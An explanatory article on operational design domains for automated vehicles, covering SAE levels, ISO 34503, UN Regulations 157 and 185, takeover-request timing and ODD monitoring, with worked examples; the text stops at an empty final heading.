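# Leaving the operational design domain as a trigger for human takeover in AI-enabled machines

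## What is an operational design domain, and where did the idea come from?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated machine is designed to work. The term comes from automated driving, where the conditions include the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the speed. If a manufacturer builds a feature that drives a car on dry motorways in daylight, those conditions are its ODD, and the feature should not be running on a wet country lane at night. Engineers use the ODD to choose tests, and manufacturers use it to tell buyers and regulators what a product is for. When conditions fall outside the ODD, or are about to, many automated vehicles prompt a person to take over or bring themselves to a safe state, often a stop.

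### The driving task and the six levels

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a document published by the engineering association SAE International. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), starts from the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, reacting to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task does not include choosing a destination or deciding when to travel. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can perform this whole task on a sustained basis. Emergency braking does not qualify because it acts only briefly.

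The fallback is what happens when a system cannot continue, either because something has broken or because the vehicle is leaving the ODD. SAE's levels sort driving features largely by who drives and who must provide the fallback.

| Level | SAE's name | Who performs the driving task | Who must act as fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
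| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver, while the system either steers or controls speed | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System steers and controls speed; driver watches the road and supervises | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | A person who is ready to take over on request | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | Unlimited |

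An automation level applies to a feature rather than to the whole car, so one car can have a Level 2 motorway assistant and a Level 4 parking function.

A Level 3 system relies on a human to take over when it is about to leave its ODD. The person in the driver's seat may stop supervising but must stay able to respond to a takeover request (a "request to intervene" in J3016), which the system has to issue early enough for them to respond appropriately. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights. A Level 4 motorway feature may still alert the person when the motorway is about to end. That alert could look identical to a Level 3 takeover request, but the Level 4 car has to deal with the situation by itself if the person is asleep.

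Few Level 3 features have reached the market, and their ODDs are narrow. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that, until recently, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot and BMW's Personal Pilot worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways, and cost €6,000 to €7,000. Mercedes-Benz later raised its limit to 95 km/h, but customers were still disappointed, partly because the systems kept deactivating. BMW is discontinuing its system in the 2026 facelift of the 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop Drive Pilot from two of its facelifted models. Even when every handover goes well, a narrow ODD means that drivers have paid for a feature they can seldom use.

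### "Designed to function" and "able to function"

SAE International defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". Its examples of these conditions are restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics.

The manufacturer sets the ODD, and may make it narrower than the technology requires. SAE International says the limits generally reflect what the technology can do, but may also reflect revenue potential or the manufacturer's approach to managing risk. A robotaxi company might keep its cars in the city centre because the customers are there, even if the software would work just as well in the suburbs. Manufacturers also assign automation levels according to design intent, so a feature designed for Level 5 does not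 drop to Level 4 because it meets one road it cannot handle.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme affiliated with SAE, concludes from this in its best practice for describing an ODD that a third party cannot determine a vehicle's complete ODD by testing it (AVSC, 2020). That seems right, because a tester can discover where a car fails, but test drives will not reveal a boundary that the manufacturer drew for business reasons. The consortium therefore makes manufacturers responsible for describing their ODDs in enough detail for customers, regulators and road operators.

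Whether a car is "able to function" in given conditions is an empirical question, and the answer may not match what the car was designed for. A car may leave its ODD in conditions that it could have managed. The takeover request is then a nuisance, and it exposes the driver to the risks of a handover for little benefit. The opposite case is worse. Every condition in the ODD holds, but the car's learned model misidentifies an oddly shaped trailer. Because the car is still within its ODD, a check that only compares conditions with the written ODD would not raise an alarm.

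Standards writers do not always distinguish the claim that a system is designed for certain conditions from the finding that it can drive safely in them. *Road Vehicles* (2023), the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 34503, introduces the ODD as the conditions within which a system "can perform" the driving task safely. A concept paper from ASAM, a standards association for automation and measuring systems, similarly describes it as the environment in which a vehicle "can drive safely". Both phrasings make the ODD sound like a finding about the machine. In a well-engineered product the design claim and the finding would coincide, but writing down an ODD does not show that they do. Showing this is a large part of a manufacturer's safety case.

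### From driving modes to the ODD

The first edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), used the term "driving mode" instead of "operational design domain". It described the higher levels as those in which the system performs the whole driving task "during a given driving mode or trip". A driving mode was a type of driving with its own demands, such as merging onto an expressway, cruising at high speed or crawling through a traffic jam.

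The driving mode turned out to be too coarse a category. Two journeys along the same motorway at the same speed, one in sunshine and one in fog, could count as the same driving mode, though a camera-based system might manage only the first. The September 2016 revision of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) replaced the term with "ODD" in many of its uses. An ODD could still include driving modes, along with limits on geography, road, environment, traffic, speed and time. One of the revision's examples was a system designed to work only inside a military base, below 25 mph and in daylight.

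The definition changed again soon afterwards, when the June 2018 edition of J3016 dropped driving modes. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary of automated driving, reproduces that edition's wording. By 2021 SAE International was advising against using "driving mode" to describe the ODD, saying the term is imprecise and leaves out many of the relevant conditions.

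The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published its Federal Automated Vehicle Policy in 2016, which AVSC counts as the first published US guidance on automated vehicles. In its amended 2017 guidance, the agency, like SAE, described the ODD in terms of intention. It wanted the ODD to describe the specific conditions in which a system or feature "is intended to function".

The idea is older than the name. SAE International points out that driverless people movers and airport shuttles have run for decades. They count as Level 4 because their surroundings are simple, with a fixed course, physical barriers against intruders and protection from the weather. Their engineers built this domain as well as the vehicles. A Level 3 feature that operates on an open road in mixed traffic and bad weather has a much harder task, despite its lower level.

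Aviation also has a similar concept, the flight envelope, which is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. Pilots and flight computers try to keep the aircraft inside it. The similarity is only partial, and it doesn't prove that the ODD came from the flight envelope. A flight envelope consists mostly of physical quantities that describe the aircraft's own motion and the air around it, whereas an ODD also has to cover other road users, painted lines and roadworks, which are much harder to reduce to an instrument reading.

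J3016 is now under revision. ISO publishes a technically equivalent version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which BSI's catalogue lists as current but under review. ISO/SAE opened the project for a successor in August 2023. The taxonomy has also been debated enough to become a research subject, and *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) examines its evolution, its critics and its possible future.

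### How engineers write an ODD down

A sales brochure could reasonably summarise an ODD as "motorways in good weather", but two engineers could disagree about whether a given drizzle counts as good weather, and a computer could not interpret the phrase. Several organisations have therefore tried to standardise how ODDs are written.

AVSC wrote its four-step framework with managed fleets of Level 4 vehicles in mind. The developer identifies the road network, describes the fixed infrastructure along it, identifies operational constraints within it, and then writes a narrative that the public could follow. A lexicon supplies common terms for weather, road surfaces, infrastructure, operational constraints, road users, movable roadside objects and connectivity. A developer could also start from general road classes such as "minor arterials", but the consortium finds that approach complicated because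 the classes are subjective. In Britain, BSI refers readers of its vocabulary to PAS 1883, a specification devoted to ODDs.

ISO 34503 is the most systematic of these efforts. It provides a hierarchical taxonomy with three top-level categories: scenery elements (things that stay in place, such as roads and traffic lights), environmental conditions (weather, airborne particles, light, connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Each category divides further. For example, scenery includes the drivable area, which includes the lane specification, which includes lane markings, with values such as clear, blurred, temporary or absent.

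If a manufacturer names an attribute high up in the tree, ISO treats everything beneath it as included. A manufacturer that lists "rainfall" without further detail has therefore claimed that its system can handle rain of any intensity. If the system can cope only with light rain, below 2.5 mm per hour, the manufacturer must specify that limit in the ODD.

Attributes can also depend on one another. ISO gives the example of a system with a top speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. An ODD can include time limits as well, such as allowing heavy rain for up to two minutes.

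ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain and the current operational domain. The target operational domain is the real environment in which somebody wants to deploy the vehicle, such as a particular city with all its weather. The current operational domain is the set of conditions the vehicle is experiencing right now. ISO is somewhat inconsistent about whether the ODD or the target domain is larger. It says in one passage that the target domain will often be larger, then a few lines later that the reader should in general expect the reverse. It also says that in all practical cases an ODD will fail to cover everything that can happen in the target domain, so it wants the ODD's boundary defined objectively and the vehicle equipped with fallback manoeuvres for when it crosses that boundary.

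The scope of ISO 34503 excludes monitoring, which matters a lot for human takeover: "It does not cover the monitoring requirements of the ODD attributes." The body of the standard does require that the system or a dispatcher be able to compare current conditions with the ODD, and it explains that monitoring has to forecast an approaching boundary far enough in advance. But a rainfall limit of 2.5 mm per hour is of little use if the car cannot distinguish 2 mm per hour from 4, and the standard doesn't specify how accurately the car must measure rainfall or how quickly it must notice a change. A manufacturer will have to look elsewhere for those requirements.

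The remaining step is a format that software can process. ASAM is developing one called OpenODD, which ISO described in 2023 as still in development. With a shared format, a test engineer could search a library for scenarios inside, outside or on the edge of a given ODD, and different companies' tools could interpret the same file the same way.

### A worked example

This example ODD, for a Level 3 motorway feature, has five attributes grouped under ISO's three branches. The feature and its numbers are invented for illustration.

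| ODD attribute | ISO branch | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Scenery elements | Motorway with separated carriageways; no slip roads, no roadworks |
| Speed | Dynamic elements | 0 to 130 km/h |
| Rainfall | Environmental conditions | 0 to 5 mm per hour |
| Visibility | Environmental conditions | At least 200 m |
| Lane markings | Scenery elements | Clear on both sides of the lane |

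The top speed matches the 130 km/h that United Nations rules now allow for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, according to S&P Global. The 200 m visibility figure follows from that speed. At 130 km/h a car covers about 36 m per second. If the system needs one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², the car stops after roughly 36 + 130 = 166 m, so 200 m leaves a modest margin on a dry road.

As a condition that a computer can check, with $v$ for speed in km/h, $r$ for rainfall in mm per hour and $s$ for visibility in metres, the vehicle is inside the ODD when

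$$\text{road} = \text{motorway}, \quad 0 \le v \le 130, \quad r \le 5, \quad s \ge 200, \quad \text{markings} = \text{clear}.$$

All five parts must hold at once. According to SAE International, a feature operates as designed only when every variable in the ODD meets its criterion. A car travelling at 110 km/h on a well-marked motorway with 400 m of visibility is still outside the domain if the rain reaches 6 mm per hour.

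The car can control some of the attributes, such as its speed, but not others, such as rain. Where an ODD ties the permitted speed to the weather, as in ISO's 70 and 40 km/h example, slowing down may keep the car inside the domain and avoid a takeover request. The five-line example has no such link, so if rain exceeds the limit, the only option is the fallback.

The table also omits some conditions, such as snow. On a winter evening with light snow, no rain, 300 m of visibility and visible markings, all five conditions hold, so a literal check would let the feature keep running. A fuller ODD would add snowfall, temperature, light and wind, and would state whether unlisted conditions are permitted or forbidden. Forbidding them is safer but, taken literally, would switch the feature off whenever anything unforeseen appeared.

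### Attempts to make the ODD measurable

A taxonomy lets the manufacturer record the figure of 5 mm per hour but doesn't explain how to determine it. Two proposals from 2020 and 2021 address different parts of this problem.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced the "operating envelope specification" in *Automated Driving System Safety Measurement Part 1* (Griffor, Wollman and Greer, 2021). NIST presents it as a complement to the ODD, which developers use to design vehicles. The specification is meant to support measuring how a vehicle performs and, eventually, testing and certification. In the motorway example, a designer would learn from the ODD that the feature must work in rain of up to 5 mm per hour. A tester would have to be able to use a measurement specification to establish what "work" means in that rain and whether the car does it.

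NIST continued this work by sponsoring a project at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) to quantify the operating conditions of automated vehicles through ODD elements. VTTI describes the result as an "initial foundational tool", which is still some way from a certification test. A later NIST report combines detailed specifications of vehicle behaviour with performance metrics and scenario-based tests, some of them in simulation.

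The other proposal goes straight for the boundary. Cho (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems*, an MIT thesis, observes that engineers had no clear standard or systematic process for determining an ODD, and derives one from risk. The method first identifies which conditions matter to the system's performance. Each becomes one dimension of a space, so that every point in the space is a particular combination of, say, speed, rainfall and visibility. The analyst then looks for the boundary around the combinations in which the risk from the automation failing at its intended function stays acceptable. If $R(x)$ is the risk under conditions $x$, and $R_{\max}$ the highest risk anyone is willing to accept, the domain is

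$$\text{ODD} = \{x : R(x) \le R_{\max}\}.$$

This reverses the usual order. The engineer studies what the system can do and derives the ODD from the result, so the conditions in which the system is "designed to function" are, by construction, those in which it is "able to function". It also shows that the motorway table is crude, because the table sets five separate limits while real risk depends on combinations of conditions. Rain of 4 mm per hour might be harmless at 80 km/h and dangerous at 130 km/h, but the table permits both. Rain of 7 mm per hour might be acceptable at 60 km/h, but the table forbids it.

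The method requires knowing $R(x)$ for each combination of attribute values. Ten values for each of five attributes give 100,000 combinations, and serious failures are rare enough that each combination could need a great deal of real or simulated driving. Cho demonstrated the method on a forward collision avoidance system, which is much simpler than a complete ADS. The calculation also covers only the dimensions the analyst included, so it can miss snow, as the table did. Finally, $R_{\max}$ is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, so it can't be determined by measurement.

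Cho then asks who keeps the machine inside the ODD once it has been defined. The system can do this itself at Levels 3 and 4, but the driver must do it at Levels 1 and 2. Drawing on accidents involving driving automation and the literature on human cognition, Cho identifies several ways drivers fail at this task. They may have no means of observing the relevant condition, miss it even though it is visible, or see it without knowing that it lies outside the ODD. The causes include over-trust in the automation and poor predictions of upcoming road conditions. At Level 3, the machine does this monitoring in place of the driver, so the reliability of a takeover request depends on how accurately the machine detects its own operating conditions.

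## What counts as leaving the domain, and what must happen then?

An automated car can become unfit to keep driving in three ways. Conditions may fall outside its ODD, for example because the rain is too heavy. A component such as a radar unit may fail. Or a learned model may become unreliable even though conditions remain within the ODD and all the hardware works, as with the misidentified trailer.

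People often confuse ODD exits, component failures and unreliable models because each can end with a takeover request, but they call for different checks. A car can detect an ODD exit by comparing conditions with a written list, and it can detect many component failures through self-tests. An unreliable model may give no sign that anything is wrong. One event can also belong to several categories. Heavy spray from a lorry could put a car outside its ODD, block a camera and make the model miss a motorcycle.

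### Which triggers the rules name

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed within a motorway lane while the driver does something else. These systems may run only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version of the regulation took effect in January 2021 and covered speeds up to 60 km/h, according to *UN R157*, a page on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs. The limit has been 130 km/h since January 2023.

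Regulation No. 157 divides the events that require a takeover request into planned and unplanned ones, and most ODD exits are one or the other. A planned event is known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the chosen route. An unplanned event is unknown to the system in advance, but the rule-makers assume it is very likely to happen. Their examples are roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling from a truck. The driver can switch the system on only if the environment and infrastructure allow it to operate, and the system must issue a takeover request immediately if they no longer do.

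The regulation covers component failures separately. When the system detects any failure that affects its ability to meet the regulation's requirements, it must ask the driver to take over at once. A single broken sensor normally counts as an ordinary failure. The United Nations uses "severe" only for rarer problems, such as the loss of an essential control unit, the power supply or the brakes.

The regulation does not list an unreliable model as a reason for a takeover request. The car's data recorder has to log why each request occurred, and the minimum list of reasons consists of planned events, unplanned events, an absent or unavailable driver, system failure, and the driver's use of the brake, accelerator or indicator. If a system requested a takeover because it detected that its own model was unreliable, a manufacturer using only these reasons would have to log the request as an unplanned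 event or a system failure, and an investigator could not tell from the log whether the cause was the model, fog or a broken sensor.

The United Nations regulation deals with model errors mainly before the car goes on sale. A "single perception malfunction without failure" should not cause a hazardous event, and the manufacturer has to show the approval authority how the design prevents this. The authority also has to check that the manufacturer has analysed situations inside the ODD in which the system might misinterpret its surroundings. This approach is sensible for errors the car cannot detect, since they cannot trigger a takeover request, but less satisfactory for errors it could detect. A general clause requires the system to recognise "all situations" in which it needs to hand back control, but the regulation sets no threshold for how unreliable a model may become before it must do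 so.

| Trigger | Example | Treatment in Regulation No. 157 | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD exit | The motorway ends, or fog appears | Named, as a planned or unplanned event | Takeover request, in advance if planned and on detection if unplanned |
| Component failure | A radar unit stops working | Named, as a failure | Immediate takeover request; after a severe failure the car may start stopping at once |
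| Unreliable model inside the ODD | The model misidentifies a trailer | Not named as a reason for a request | The manufacturer must show that the design tolerates single errors |

### From takeover request to standstill

A takeover request (a "transition demand" in this regulation) begins with a visual signal plus a sound, a vibration or both. If the driver is watching a film on the car's screen, the system must suspend it as soon as the request starts. Within four seconds the warning must become stronger and include something the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still. The system keeps driving during this phase. It may slow down, but it generally may not stop unless traffic or an obstacle requires it.

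The driver can end the request by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel is also enough if the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road ahead. If the driver does none of these things, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which ends in a standstill. This may start "earliest 10 s after the start of the transition demand". The ten seconds is a minimum wait, and the regulation does not set it as a deadline for the driver. Experiments have to establish whether people can take over safely within that time.

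The ten-second rule does not apply after a severe failure, when the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake as hard as necessary, whatever stage the takeover request has reached.

During the minimum risk manoeuvre the car switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s², with brief exceptions. It should stop wherever the risk is lowest, which may mean changing lanes to reach the hard shoulder. If it cannot do that, it stops in its lane. Afterwards the system switches off, and the driver can reactivate it only after restarting the car.

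Suppose that a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a fog bank 200 metres ahead, and that its ODD excludes fog. Its speed is 36.1 metres per second, so it reaches the fog after

$$t = \frac{200}{36.1} \approx 5.5 \text{ seconds},$$

while in ten seconds it would cover about 361 metres. Braking from that speed at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds and a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{36.1^2}{2 \times 4} \approx 163 \text{ metres}.$$

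If the driver does not respond and the car holds its speed until the stopping manoeuvre begins, the sequence looks like this.

| Time since request | Distance covered | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | The system detects the fog and issues the request |
| 4 s at the latest | 144 m | The warning becomes stronger |
| 5.5 s | 200 m | The car enters the fog |
| 10 s at the earliest | 361 m | The stopping manoeuvre begins |
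| 19 s | 524 m | The car is at a standstill |

The car would travel 324 metres through conditions that its ODD excludes, 161 of them at full speed. No competent design would do this, and the regulation would not permit it, because it requires the system to adapt its speed to the weather and be able to stop for a stationary vehicle. The United Nations requires sensors to reach at least 46 metres ahead at 60 km/h. If the sensors can still reach that far in the fog, the car could slow to 60 km/h before entering it by braking at about 2.6 m/s² for 7.6 seconds, which is well short of an emergency stop. Even so, it would enter the fog more than two seconds before the stopping manoeuvre may begin.

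The system has to be able to drive safely for a while after an unplanned exit. If it switched off at the edge of a fog bank, for example, nobody would be driving until the person in the seat reacted.

Besides the ODD, Regulation No. 157 defines a "boundary of functional operation", the physical limits within which the system is able to drive, including during takeover requests and minimum risk manoeuvres. If a car must still be able to drive after leaving its ODD, this boundary has to lie some distance outside the ODD.

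Suppose tests show that a motorway feature drives well in rain of up to 5 mm per hour and badly in anything heavier. If the manufacturer also sets the ODD limit at 5 mm per hour, the car will issue its takeover request just as it starts to drive badly. A limit of 4 mm per hour leaves some room for the rain to worsen while the driver reacts or the car stops. Cho's method, which draws the ODD where the risk stops being acceptable, would need a similar adjustment unless the analyst counts the risk of the handover. The regulation does not prescribe the size of any such margin. The manufacturer has to explain what happens at the limits of the ODD, and the authority checks some scenarios in which the system reaches them.

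Planned events are easier. The system has to issue the request early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. On the figures in the table, a car doing 130 km/h would need to issue the request at least 524 metres before its motorway exit. A careful manufacturer would allow more distance, because braking at 4 m/s² on a motorway is unpleasant and may surprise the driver behind.

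The sequence also works only if the driver can respond, so the car has to monitor the driver. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the system must issue a takeover request. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

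A driver who falls asleep just after the last confirmation could go 30 seconds before the warning, another 15 before the request and another 10 before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car covers almost two kilometres in those 55 seconds. If it enters the fog during this time, the driver will be asleep when they need to take over, and the safety of everyone nearby will depend on the system's margin outside its ODD.

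### Why carmakers are retreating from Level 3

These requirements help explain the poor reception of BMW's and Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 features. The frequent deactivations that S&P Global reported are almost unavoidable with a narrow ODD, because each limit adds another situation in which the driver must take control. A feature that works only below 60 km/h is useful in a traffic jam, but the driver has to take over when the jam clears.

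The manufacturer can reduce the interruptions by widening the ODD, but this is expensive. Above 60 km/h, the United Nations requires the car to be able to change lanes during its stopping manoeuvre. The car then needs sensors that cover at least nine metres to each side and reach far enough behind to detect fast traffic. It also needs a safety margin beyond each new limit. A Level 2 system avoids the ten-second problem because the driver is supposed to supervise throughout, so the manufacturer can offer it on far more roads. The withdrawal of these features is probably better evidence of how much customers value a narrow ODD than of how safe handovers are, since S&P Global's explanation is commercial and does not rest on crash data.

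### The rules adopted in 2026

Regulation No. 157 covers one kind of feature. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body responsible for these rules, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which cover automated driving systems in general. There are two regulations because countries belong to different international agreements. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The global technical regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that also accommodates countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

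The new rules contain fewer fixed tests. According to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track testing and trials on real roads.

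The regulations distinguish two kinds of feature by their fallback. An ADSF-1 feature may rely on a "fallback user", a person who has to be ready to take over. None of an ADSF-2 feature's fallback responses require a fallback user, although the vehicle may still carry people who could drive it. The distinction roughly follows the line between SAE Levels 3 and 4.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a proposal from SAE to correct draft guidance that had implied a lower standard for ADSF-2. Under SAE's text, both kinds must aim to stop the vehicle in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after an ODD exit. The drafters call the result a "mitigated risk condition", whereas Regulation No. 157 refers to minimum risk. The new phrase is weaker and arguably more accurate, since stopping a car in a live motorway lane does not minimise risk in an absolute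 sense.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group's experts recommended in April 2026 deleting a guidance passage on how ADSF-1 and ADSF-2 vehicles would reach a mitigated risk condition, because the group had not fully explored the differences between the two kinds. They preferred to leave the matter to the next phase of work rather than speculate.

For features with a fallback user, the rules also address whether that person is ready. One provision concerns whether the user's gaze is on "the driving task relevant area". The accompanying guidance proposal divides this area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display, and allows that a look at just one zone may be enough, depending on the feature and the situation. A user could pass such a check without noticing a stationary lorry ahead, especially if they had only glanced at the instruments. Another guidance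 proposal calls for the car to present information continuously, for instance through ambient lighting or dashboard colours, so that the user knows enough to take over.

The ODD is central to the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, says that manufacturers must describe their system's ODD and show that they have validated the system for its intended scope. A guidance proposal from the European Commission would let assessors choose test scenarios inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, and run some of them virtually. Tests outside the ODD matter for takeover because the car has to keep driving there while it waits for a response.

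The regulations do not yet provide a standard vocabulary for writing the ODD. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the original versions leave out an ODD taxonomy and remote assistance, both of which the drafting group may take up later. For now, two manufacturers could describe the same limits in different terms, although both could use the taxonomy in ISO 34503.

An ODD can also leave out conditions that affect how well a car drives. WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, pointed out that the ODD does not define traffic behaviour, and asked for a correction to a sentence in the draft guidance that implied it did. Drivers in one city might merge much more aggressively than drivers in another with the same roads, weather and traffic density. A car moved from the calmer city to the other would still be within its ODD, but its model for predicting what other drivers will do could be much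 less reliable.

### When the new rules take effect

Regulation No. 185 would enter into force around 30 January 2027, not in roughly one month as UN News reported. In a depositary notice, the United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the parties to the 1958 agreement on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force on the day that period ends. Regulation No. 157 followed the same timetable. Its draft went out on 22 July 2020, and it took effect on 22 January 2021. The notice does not cover Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries have to put into effect through their own laws.

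The World Forum is due to discuss the guidance in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026). If this schedule and the regulation's both hold, authorities will spend their first weeks under Regulation No. 185 without agreed guidance on what an adequate ODD description or safety case contains. The guidance cannot add obligations, so it will not fill gaps in the regulation itself. The drafting group expects at least two rounds of amendments to the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

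In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) provides for the approval of fully automated vehicles, and its current consolidated version dates from March 2026. Human takeover matters less there, because these vehicles are meant to drive without a person supervising them. China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems on 30 July 2026, which according to GlobalAutoRegs will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. The standard requires a Level 3 car to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre if the fallback user does not take over, and to be capable of changing lanes to do so. In the United States, NHTSA (2026) has asked for public comments on the draft global regulation, including on how it might relate to future domestic action.

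### What remains uncertain after approval

One objection to all of these rules is that an ODD limits uncertainty but doesn't remove it. The manufacturer can exclude fog, snow and roadworks, but even on a clear day, customers' cars will still encounter some odd trailers and aggressive merges that it didn't anticipate.

Regulators would probably answer that they require in-service monitoring for this reason. Under the new rules, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in operation, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to authorities and use what they learn to refine their account of the hazards. Under a guidance proposal from SAE, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, degradations and limitations in a system's capabilities would count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of their frequency and severity shows that they pose one within the declared ODD.

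The regulators' answer is a good one for a fleet. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in every 10 million kilometres. One car might never make it, but 10,000 cars that each drive 10,000 kilometres a year under automation would produce about ten such errors annually, enough for an attentive manufacturer to notice a pattern. If a narrow ODD limits use of the feature to a twentieth of that distance, the same fleet produces one error every two years. The narrow ODD exposes fewer people to the risk, but it also slows the learning that the regulators' answer depends on.

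Fleet monitoring does much less for the people in the car at the moment of the error. It assesses the frequency and severity of errors across many journeys after they happen, so it cannot trigger a takeover request during the journey in question. Some errors may also go unrecorded. The recorder that Regulation No. 157 requires logs takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, failures and detected collisions, among other events. If a car misidentifies a trailer but happens to pass it safely, none of these occurs, and the manufacturer needs another source of data to discover the mistake.

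## How does a machine detect that conditions have left the domain?

A car can respond to an ODD exit only if it detects the exit. A component called an ODD monitor does this by comparing current operating conditions with the written ODD. Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain*, an article from the German research organisation's institute for cognitive systems, describes a continuous check that triggers an exit event as soon as the two no longer match. Most of the difficulty is in detecting the exit reliably. If the car does so, according to Fraunhofer, the fallback can then deal with the exit safely.

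*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats the ODD as a logical statement that the monitor evaluates as true or false for the conditions the sensors measure at the current time and place. For the five-attribute motorway example, the evaluation takes a few lines of code. Measuring the conditions is harder, and the paper describes the techniques for doing so as still largely unstandardised.

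### From a reading to a decision

An engineer who builds a monitor for the motorway feature has to find a source for each attribute in its ODD.

| ODD attribute | Possible source | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Satellite position and a digital map | The map is older than the roadworks |
| Speed | Wheel-speed sensors | Very little |
| Rainfall | Windscreen sensor, checked against a weather service | The sensor detects drops on glass, and the service reports an average over a wide area |
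| Visibility | Cameras and lidar (a laser scanner) | On an empty road there is nothing distant to detect |
| Lane markings | Cameras | Low sun hides the markings, or repair seams resemble them |

Location and speed are easy to observe. Road friction is much harder, because a car can estimate its tyres' grip mainly when they are close to slipping. A car travelling at a steady speed on a straight road may have little evidence of ice. Unusual behaviour by other road users is harder still to detect, since no instrument measures it. Engineers would have to choose a substitute, such as how often nearby cars cut in or brake hard, which would miss a pedestrian walking along the hard shoulder.

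The monitor then compares each reading with its limit and signals an exit if any reading is outside it. A single wrong reading can therefore cause a false alarm. If each of the five readings has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 5%. Each new attribute in the ODD, such as snowfall, adds another source of false alarms.

The engineer also has to decide what the machine does when a reading is missing. Treating "unknown" as "outside the domain" is cautious, but then a second of glare on the camera would trigger a takeover request. Relying briefly on the last valid reading avoids this, but the machine might keep driving after conditions have left the domain.

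Finally, detecting an exit from the ODD has to trigger a response. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) works through the argument a manufacturer would need for automated trucks that run between logistics hubs and whose ODD excludes heavy snowfall. The manufacturer has to show that the truck determines road type and snowfall correctly, recognises when either falls outside the ODD, and then starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. In this example, the general template for the argument omits the last claim, and the paper adds it when adapting the template to the trucks. Without that claim, the argument would not show that the truck acts when it detects heavy snowfall.

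Researchers differ on whether a manufacturer can prevent all exits from the ODD. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* holds that a complete safety case needs to ensure that the system will not exit its ODD, and offers four generic strategies for this. Loba and colleagues also want to prevent operation outside the ODD, but regard some exits as inevitable on open roads. Their view seems more realistic for weather, because a route planner can keep a truck off unsuitable roads but can't prevent a snow shower along the route.

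Even a perfect ODD monitor would cover only the conditions specified in the ODD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that developers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the task, and the limits of an ODD do not always match the limits of the data that a model can handle. Detecting data that the model cannot handle requires a separate model monitor.

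### Measuring a deviation

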